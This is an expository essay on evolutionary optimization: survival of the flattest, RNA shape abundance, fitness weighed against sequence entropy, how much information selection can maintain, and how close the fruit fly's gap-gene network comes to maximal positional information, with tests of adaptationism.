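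The advantage of robustness depends heavily on the mutation rate. *E. coli* has about one mutation in a thousand divisions. At that rate, the robust type's advantage in the model above is only 0.06%, and a slightly faster copier would beat it. RNA viruses are more promising candidates because they can average about one mutation per copy, but in 2003 Wilke and Adami knew of no clear case. In one often-cited experiment with vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, a strain took over when it started as a tenth of the population but not when it started as a thousandth. Chance or frequency-dependent fitness might explain that result as well as robustness does.

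*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (2007) reported a better test, in which two populations of the same virus competed. The faster-growing population won under ordinary conditions, but the more robust one won when a chemical raised the mutation rate.

The effect may still need fairly extreme conditions. In the simulations in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* (2014), groups of mutants around a steep peak beat groups on flat ground in every pairing but one. The steep group that lost was already close to the mutation rate at which it would have broken down even without a competitor.

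### Shapes that evolution rarely finds

A broad set of survivors can also win because mutation finds it first. A strand of RNA folds back on itself where its letters can pair up, and many different sequences fold into the same shape. Cowperthwaite, Economo and colleagues (2008), in *The Ascent of the Abundant*, used folding software to predict the shape of every RNA sequence from 12 to 18 letters long. The 16.8 million sequences of 12 letters fold into only 59 shapes. The second most common shape has 218,576 sequences, and one of the rarest has 109. If every sequence is equally likely, hitting the common shape scores about 6 bits and hitting the rare one scores about 17.

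The team then ran 2,400 simulations of evolution. In each one, a population of 1,000 initially identical molecules had a million generations to reach a target shape, and molecules copied themselves more often the closer their shape was to the target. There were 12 targets, some common and some rare. Populations reached common targets much more often than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.76 between a target's number of sequences and its success rate. Whether the starting shape was common or rare made no difference.

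Populations that failed to reach the target mostly ended up in shapes that were more common but less fit. The target never appeared in those runs, and in the successful ones it quickly took over nearly the whole population. So selection favored the best shape whenever it was available, and the failures happened because the right mutation never occurred. This differs from survival of the flattest, where both types are present and the slower copier wins.

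From any starting point, a population could have reached the target through some series of beneficial or harmless mutations. But most mutations of a common shape leave it unchanged or produce another common shape, so a population can drift through a great many sequences without producing a rare shape.

Each run had about 300,000 mutations. Drawing that many sequences at random from all 16.8 million would give about an 86% chance of getting at least one of the 109 that fold into the rare shape. The populations often failed to find rare shapes because each mutant differed by only a letter or so from a molecule that was already there, and many mutations repeated earlier ones. Building on earlier successes made the letter lock easy to open, but in a space this small it can be worse than guessing. Guessing has no such advantage in a space as large as that of 80-letter proteins.

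Cowperthwaite summed up the result in a press release, *Natural selection may not produce the best organisms* (2008): "Evolution gives us the easy ones, even when they are not the best." This slightly overstates the result, since populations did sometimes evolve rare shapes and would do so more often with more time. Cowperthwaite and colleagues note that even the least likely shape can evolve eventually.

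They also looked for the same bias in nature. Natural RNA molecules are too long for anyone to fold every alternative, so the team relied on a pattern from short molecules, whose common shapes tend to have long, unbroken stretches of paired letters. In 239 families of natural RNA, these stretches were longer than in shuffled versions of the same molecules. Selection for stability is unlikely to explain this on its own. Natural RNA does fold more stably than shuffled RNA, and selection for stability could have produced the long stretches as a side effect, but the stretches distinguished natural molecules from shuffled ones better than stability did. Long stretches could still be useful in some other way.

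### Fitness against numbers

Even when a population has had plenty of time to find everything, the number of sequences still matters, because chance can undo what selection has achieved. *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) works out the long-run balance for populations in which mutation is rare. Each new mutant takes over or disappears before the next arises, so the population nearly always consists of a single genotype and occasionally switches to another.

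In a standard model of a population of N individuals, a single mutant that is r times as fit as the rest takes over with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^(−N))

In a population of 100, a mutant that is 1% fitter than the rest takes over about 1.57% of the time. A neutral mutant does so 1% of the time, and a mutant that reverses the 1% improvement does so about 0.59% of the time. The improvement is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to take over as its reversal. In general, this ratio is r^(N−1), where r is the fitness of the fitter type relative to the other and N is the population size.

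If mutation in both directions is equally common, the population must spend 2.7 times as long with the fitter genotype for the switches to balance. Applying the same reasoning to every pair of genotypes gives a rule for the whole space:

long-run probability of a genotype ∝ f^ν

Here f is the genotype's fitness, and ν grows with population size and is N − 1 in this model. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, show that the rule holds closely in many other models. In the most widely used one, ν is 2(N − 1).

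A class of K equally fit genotypes then has a total weight of

K × f^ν

so a large class can outweigh a fitter but smaller one. Suppose one genotype is 1% fitter than 1,000 others. The population will have the best genotype more than half the time only if 1.01^ν exceeds 1,000, which requires ν to exceed about 694. In a population of 100, it has the best genotype about 0.3% of the time. In a population of 1,000, the figure is about 95%.

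This makes the complaint about target size exact. Taking logarithms turns the weight into log K + ν log f, so the number of genotypes matters as well as fitness, and the population size determines how much fitness matters. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* calls log K "sequence entropy", by analogy with physics. A small population drifts towards mediocre genotypes because most genotypes are mediocre, much as the gas in the box ends up evenly spread. Sella and Hirsh call the quantity that balances fitness against chance "free fitness", after free energy, which plays the same role in physics.

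They also found that, once the balance is reached, harmful mutations spread through populations as often as beneficial ones. Biologists who held the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution had assumed otherwise. Counting only the beneficial mutations would make a population appear to be improving when it was not.

A population may almost never have the best genotype, even when selection favours the better letter at every position. Suppose a genotype has 100 positions, each with a better and a worse letter, and each worse letter lowers fitness by 0.01%. If ν is 10,000, each position has the better letter about 73% of the time. The perfect genotype is about 500 billion times more likely than any particular genotype with 73 better letters. But about 2 × 10²⁴ genotypes have 73 better letters, and the population has the perfect one only about once in 40 trillion observations.

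These figures describe populations that have had time to settle, which can take very long. In humans, a given DNA letter mutates roughly once in 100 million generations, and a letter that doesn't affect fitness takes about that long to change across the whole population. No species lasts for 100 million human generations. The figures also apply only if the environment stays the same and mutations are rare. Manhart and colleagues recommend the rule for stretches of fewer than about 1,000 DNA letters and exclude viruses, whose mutation rates are too high. The model of fast and robust copiers is a better guide for viruses.

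### How much information selection can hold

The 100 positions are not perfect, but they aren't random either. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure how far selection has moved a population away from where mutation and drift alone would have left it. Let ψ(g) be the probability of finding genotype g with selection, and φ(g) the probability without it. The information is

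D = Σ ψ(g) × log₂ (ψ(g) / φ(g))

Unlike functional information, D scores a lucky accident differently from a product of selection, because it depends on how evolution would turn out if it were repeated many times.

When a position has two possible letters and selection fixes one of them completely, the position holds 1 bit. A position with the better letter 73% of the time holds only 0.16 bits, so the 100 positions in the example hold 16 bits in total. Many weak preferences can add up to a lot of information even when no single letter is certain.

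Selection can add information only as fast as differences in fitness allow. Hledík and colleagues measure the cost of selection, C, by the first of the two divergences in Frank's formula, which compares the types' shares with and without selection. They prove that the average gain in information per generation is at most

k × N × C

where k is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 for sexual ones whose parents both go through selection. In the earlier example of two equally common types, one of which leaves twice as many descendants, C was about 0.082 bits. An asexual population of 1,000 could therefore gain at most 82 bits in that generation, and usually far less.

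Earlier researchers had proposed a much lower limit, equal to the cost without the factor of N. That limit is right for very strong selection. If one individual in a population of 100 carries a useful mutation and nobody else reproduces, the mutation takes over in a single generation, which yields 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6 bits. A mutation with a slight advantage will probably die out, but selection slightly raises its chance of taking over at a proportionally much lower cost, and the yield can approach 100 bits per bit of cost. Strong selection is wasteful because much of its cost goes into making the mutation spread faster than necessary.

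By this bound, a sexual population of 10,000 with a cost of 0.03 bits could gain up to 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that is up to 600 million bits, about a tenth of what the human genome could hold if selection determined every letter. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this much accumulated, because some selection was probably strong, and changes in what it favoured would have undone earlier gains.

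Maintaining information also takes selection, because new mutations keep eroding it. If selection is strong enough to remove every harmful mutation immediately, one bit of selection per generation maintains about 0.69/μ bits of information, where μ is now the mutation rate at each position. If selection at each position is weak and mutation is rare, it maintains about N/μ bits.

The team checked the second figure by simulating a population of only 40 individuals, which reproduced sexually and had 1,000 genes with two versions each. Without selection, an individual has about 500 of the better versions on average. Each better version raised fitness by only 1%, yet selection raised the average to roughly 670 and maintained 88 bits. The cost was 0.0012 bits per generation, or about 71,000 bits maintained for each bit of cost. The formula for strong selection would allow only about 1,400 at the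 same mutation rate.

Sex is important to this result because it mixes parents' genes, which lets selection act on each gene more or less separately. Without mixing, a good mutation that arises in a poor genome usually disappears with it. The computer scientist Chris Watkins showed that asexual organisms can't maintain more than roughly ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is. For an RNA virus with one mutation per 10,000 letters copied, that limit is some tens of thousands of bits. Many such viruses have genomes of about 10,000 letters, which could hold 20,000 bits, so mutation may be what keeps their genomes short. In humans, N/μ is far larger than the genome, so something else must set the limit. Nobody yet knows how much information a real genome holds by this measure.

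### The same target in populations of different sizes

Population size alone can determine how close a species gets to its optimum. The table repeats the example of 100 positions, with the same fitness differences throughout.

| ν | Better letters, on average | Chance that all 100 are the better letter | Information held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52 or 53 | about 1 in 10²⁸ | 0.2 bits |
| 10,000 | 73 | about 1 in 40 trillion | 16 bits |
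| 100,000 | nearly 100 | 99.5% | 99.9 bits |

As a rule of thumb, selection improves a trait until each remaining improvement has a fitness benefit of only about 1/ν, at which point whether it spreads is mostly chance. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* (2025) derives, for a model of this kind, that long-run fitness would reach the maximum only in an infinitely large population. As a population grows, however, more mutations are present at once, so the assumption that they arise one at a time eventually fails.

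Lynch, in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, applies similar reasoning to the parts of cells. In his models, selection favours the same state in every species, but the average trait falls short of it by an amount that depends on effective population size, the size of an idealized population in which chance would be equally strong. Species can therefore come to differ substantially. Population size is thus another reason, along with the starting point, the variation and the environment, why a shared criterion can have different results. A biologist who finds a trait far from its apparent optimum can't conclude that selection favoured something else, or nothing, without knowing how large the population has been.

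## The fruit fly's gap genes: measuring how close an organism is to an optimum

To say how close a trait is to its optimum, biologists need to know how well it works, how well random versions of it would work, and how well the best possible version would work. Physicists and biologists have estimated all three for a set of genes in the fruit fly embryo.

About two hours after fertilization, the embryo is still one large cell with thousands of nuclei. Four genes are active at different strengths in different places between head and tail. They are called gap genes because losing one leaves a gap in the larva's row of segments. The mother has supplied three chemical signals, which vary along the embryo and switch the gap genes on or off. The gap genes also act on one another; *hunchback* and *knirps*, for example, suppress each other. The levels of the four gap proteins in each nucleus then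 control other genes, whose stripes of activity mark out the segments.

A biologist who knew only the four protein levels in a nucleus could estimate where in the embryo it was. Positional information measures how much uncertainty those levels remove:

I(g; x) = H(x) − H(x | g)

Here x is the position, g stands for the four levels, and H is uncertainty in bits. Levels that revealed only whether a nucleus was in the front or back half would carry 1 bit. Measurements of real embryos give about 4.3 bits of information about position (not bits of optimization), as much as learning which of 20 equal stretches of the embryo a nucleus is in. The typical error is about 1% of the embryo's length, roughly the distance between neighbouring nuclei. There are 20 stretches rather than 100 because individual errors are often larger than the typical one and can go in either direction.

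### Random networks and optimized ones

*Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle* (Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues, 2025) models the embryo as a row of 70 nuclei. In each nucleus, each gap gene's activity depends on the three maternal signals and the four gap proteins. Each of these influences has a strength and a threshold concentration, which gives the model more than 50 adjustable parameters. The gap proteins also break down and diffuse into neighbouring nuclei.

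With unlimited molecules and time, a network could identify every nucleus without error, which would take log₂ 70, or about 6.1 bits. But a real nucleus holds at most about 6,000 molecules of each gap protein, made from about 500 RNA copies of the gene, so random fluctuations matter. Sokolowski and colleagues set the maximum production rates to match these measurements and allowed the embryo 166 minutes from fertilization. They then looked for the parameters that gave the most positional information within those limits.

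For comparison, the team generated about 1.58 million networks with parameters drawn at random from broad but realistic ranges. Nearly all of these formed no pattern and carried about 0 bits. The team estimates that a random network has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 4 bits, though the sample is too small to show directly how much less.

The optimized networks came from separate computer searches, most of which started from random parameters. Each search changed one parameter at a time. It kept changes that increased positional information and, early on, some that reduced it, to avoid getting stuck at a poor local optimum. The searches easily found networks with more than 4 bits. None of the more than 1,000 runs produced a network above 5 bits, and letting the networks make more protein within the same maximum rates hardly helped.

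One optimized network closely resembled the fly's. It carried 4.2 bits, compared with 4.2 to 4.3 measured in real embryos, a difference of about 2.5%. Its patterns of gene activity and random variation were also similar, and it had most of the same interactions between genes.

To find this network, the team first added a weak pull towards the real fly's pattern to the search, then removed it and checked that the network was still at a peak. The match therefore shows that there is a peak very near the fly, but not that maximizing positional information leads to that peak rather than another. Searches without the pull repeatedly found networks with a broadly fly-like layout, but they also found quite different networks that carried about as much information.

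The team also tried fitting the parameters directly to the fly's average gene activity. Those fits carried less positional information than the optimized network and often got stuck at poor solutions. Refitting the optimized network's more than 50 parameters to the data barely improved its match with the fly, which is good evidence for the optimization model.

### Near the optimum, and hard to reach

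If typical random networks carry 0 bits of positional information and the best possible ones carry no more than 5, the real embryo, with 4.3 bits, is at least 86% of the way from random to best, which leaves little room for improvement. This assumes that the searches didn't miss something much better. Fewer than one in a million random networks reach 4 bits, so reaching that level also counts as more than 20 bits of optimization, a measure of how unlikely the result would be by luck.

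A trait can reach a high percentage of the optimum and still score few bits of optimization. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, calculated how much visual information 1,141 light receptors would capture when arranged in a regular grid and when scattered at random. The grid was always better, but only slightly. The human retina's rather irregular layout is therefore close to the optimum in this respect, but because almost any other layout would be too, it gets almost no bits of optimization by this measure.

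Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, acknowledges that saying an organism maximizes some measure predicts very little if random mechanisms already score highly on it. Bauer and colleagues use the retina to show that individuals can differ widely and still all be near an optimum. But by Bialek's standard, the retina gives little reason to think that selection optimized the positions of its receptors. The gap genes are better evidence of selection because random networks do so badly.

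A peak can also include many different networks. Near the best parameter values, performance is approximately

F = F_max − ½ Σ λᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is some combination of parameters, θᵢ* is its best value, and λᵢ is how steeply performance falls as the combination moves away from that value. If λ is 1, a change of 0.1 costs 0.005 units of performance. If λ is 0.0001, a change of 10 costs the same. Bauer and colleagues found that λ varied widely in most of the systems they studied, which included crab neurons and the way genes respond to *hunchback* and *Krüppel* in the fly embryo. Organisms could therefore differ a great deal in some combinations of parameters while performing almost equally well.

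Despite this tolerance, the number of gap genes matters. When Sokolowski and colleagues optimized networks with only one or two gap genes, none reached 4 bits, even when allowed as many molecules in total as the fly uses. Networks with three genes could carry about as much information as the real one, and a fifth gene added little.

Other flies may use some of the alternatives. Early work suggests that gap genes in related species are active in broadly similar regions, but that some regions have shifted or swapped places. *Quantitative system drift compensates for altered maternal inputs* (Wotton et al., 2015) describes how insects can keep the same pattern of segments while the signals and regulation behind it change. Ancestry probably affects which of several equally good networks a species has.

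### From random to optimal on one scale

Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, give a way to estimate how strongly optimized a system is without assuming that it is at a peak. A researcher proposes a utility function U, which scores how well each set of parameters θ does some job. The probability of finding those parameters is then

P(θ) ∝ e^(βU(θ))

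If β is zero, every option is equally likely. As β grows, better options become more likely, and when it is very large only the best remain. This weighting is the same as the previous section's weighting of genotypes by fitness if U is the logarithm of fitness and β is ν.

Suppose there are four possible networks. A has a utility of 0, B has 1, and C and D tie for best with 2.

| Network | Utility | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | Very large β |
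|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 25% | 40% | 49% | 50% |
| D | 2 | 25% | 40% | 49% | 50% |

Even a very large β doesn't favour C over D. It only halves the number of options, which is 1 bit of optimization.

Suppose a biologist examines ten unrelated organisms and finds one with B, five with C and four with D. Their average utility is 1.9. These observations are most probable when β is about 1.8, which makes them about 67 times as probable as β = 0 does. Ten networks picked at random would have an average utility of 1.9 or more only about 0.6% of the time. The biologist can therefore reject the idea that nothing optimized these networks, even though one of the ten isn't at the optimum.

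The size of β depends on the units of utility, since doubling every utility halves β. Młynarski and colleagues therefore also use a normalized score, which is 0 for the average random option and 1 for the best. The ten organisms score 0.87, because their average utility of 1.9 is 87% of the way from the random average of 1.25 to the maximum of 2.

Młynarski and colleagues consider it too restrictive to ask only whether a system is at its optimum, because harmful mutations may keep it below that optimum or it may still be improving. Their test compares β = 0 with all positive values of β. But a positive β may show only a slight preference for better options, so the estimated value matters as well as the test result.

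The method needs independent observations. Ten flies that inherited the same network from a common ancestor count as little more than one observation. In the example, one organism with C would be no evidence of optimization, because half of all random choices are as good. For the gap genes, one species can be strong evidence because so few random networks do as well. The strength of that evidence still depends on the baseline, as it did for random proteins, because wider parameter ranges could make good networks look rarer.

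### Choosing what to measure

The most obvious objection is that the researcher chooses the utility function. If researchers try enough functions, they will probably find one that the organism comes close to maximizing, whether or not selection was involved. *Bayesian efficient coding* describes a method that searches possible functions for the one whose optimum best matches real neurons in the visual system. That is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but the same neurons can't provide an independent test of it.

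Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a related criticism in 1979. They pointed to the spandrels of San Marco in Venice, the curved surfaces between the arches that hold up the domes. The building needed these surfaces anyway, and artists covered them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect built the spandrels to display them. Bialek treats the argument as a caution, and replies that many shapes would have displayed the mosaics well but only a few could have supported a dome. In his view, anyone who proposes an optimum should define what counts as best and what is possible, and show that the problem is hard.

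Testing one function on many species also makes it harder to choose the function after seeing the answer. In 1952 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow worked out the best size for the small lenses in an insect's eye. Narrower lenses leave room for more of them, but each one blurs the image more. The best compromise is roughly

d = √(λR)

where d is the width of a lens, R is the radius of the head, and λ is now the wavelength of light. An insect with a head four times as wide should have lenses twice as wide. Barlow measured insects of different sizes in a Cambridge museum and found that their lenses did follow this rule.

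The choice of positional information also has some independent support. *Searching for physical principles of morphogenesis* describes work by Petkova and colleagues, who assumed that nuclei respond to the four protein levels in the mathematically best way for estimating position. That assumption predicts how the stripes should move in mutants with altered gap-gene patterns, so observations of mutants could refute it. But these experiments test how well the embryo uses the information in the gap proteins, not whether the gap genes provide as much information as they could.

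### Orzack and Sober's test

Even a very close fit doesn't show that selection produced the best available trait. Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994), separate three claims about a trait. The weakest is that selection played some part in its evolution. A stronger one is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection alone is enough to explain the trait, and that the trait is the best available in the population.

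They propose accepting the strongest claim only if the model's numbers match the observations within sampling error and all individuals match the prediction equally well. Suppose a model predicts that every wasp should dig a new nest 60% of the time and enter another wasp's nest the rest of the time. If instead 60% of wasps always dig and the other 40% always enter, the average matches the model, but no wasp behaves as predicted.

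Their example of a success is a real study of this choice in digger wasps. In a New Hampshire population, the average matched the model and individual wasps didn't differ significantly in how often they chose each option. The model failed for a Michigan population. In their other example, researchers compared 12 strains of a parasitic wasp, each bred from a single female. Models of the best ratio of sons to daughters predicted the direction of change for most strains, but the predicted numbers were wrong and the strains differed from each other. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection had been important but that the evidence didn't show the ratios to be optimal. Among hundreds of other tests of optimality models, they found none that met both requirements.

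The gap-gene study does well on the first requirement, at least for the total amount of information. The second requires comparing genetically different strains of fly, but Sokolowski and colleagues compared their networks with the typical pattern of the species.

Whether the second requirement conflicts with the finding that organisms near an optimum can vary a lot depends on what the researcher claims is optimal. If strains had different networks but all carried about 4.3 bits of positional information, the claim that this information is at its maximum could still be true, but the claim that selection favoured one particular network would fail.

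### Maximum or pass mark

Sokolowski and colleagues conclude that selection was strong enough to push the gap genes towards an optimum. Good networks are so rare that pure luck is an unlikely explanation, but a survival threshold could produce much the same result. Suppose selection eliminated every embryo with less than 4 bits of information and treated all the others alike. Networks with more information are presumably rarer, so most surviving lineages would be slightly above 4 bits, as the fly is. The best possible networks carry less than 5 bits, so a network just above the threshold would already be close to the optimum.

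To tell the two explanations apart, biologists would need flies whose embryos differed slightly in positional information but were otherwise alike. They could let these flies compete, as Lenski did with his bacteria. If flies with 4.4 bits left more descendants than flies with 4.3, selection would still be favouring more information. If both left about as many, the pass-mark explanation would be more plausible, though a very small advantage would be hard to detect.

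Such an experiment would also help with the objection that positional information isn't fitness. Sokolowski and colleagues acknowledge that they only postulate it as a stand-in for fitness, and their results show how a network could carry a lot of positional information but still produce an embryo with low fitness. Some networks with three gap genes carry about as much information as the real network, but in places their errors exceed 5% to 10% of the embryo's length. An embryo with one badly misplaced segment might die even if the rest of its body were laid out precisely. The researchers also found that some networks hold their pattern steadier than others, which could affect the genes that respond to it.

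Resource use is another difference. Bialek gives the example of the eye's most sensitive receptors, which can detect single particles of light but are among the cells that use the most energy in the body. Researchers may be able to measure that energy, but they don't know how to weigh it against the benefit of seeing better in the dark. The gap-gene study avoids this problem by using the number of molecules and the time available in the real fly. It therefore shows that the fly makes good use of the proteins it produces, but not whether it would leave more offspring by producing more or fewer.
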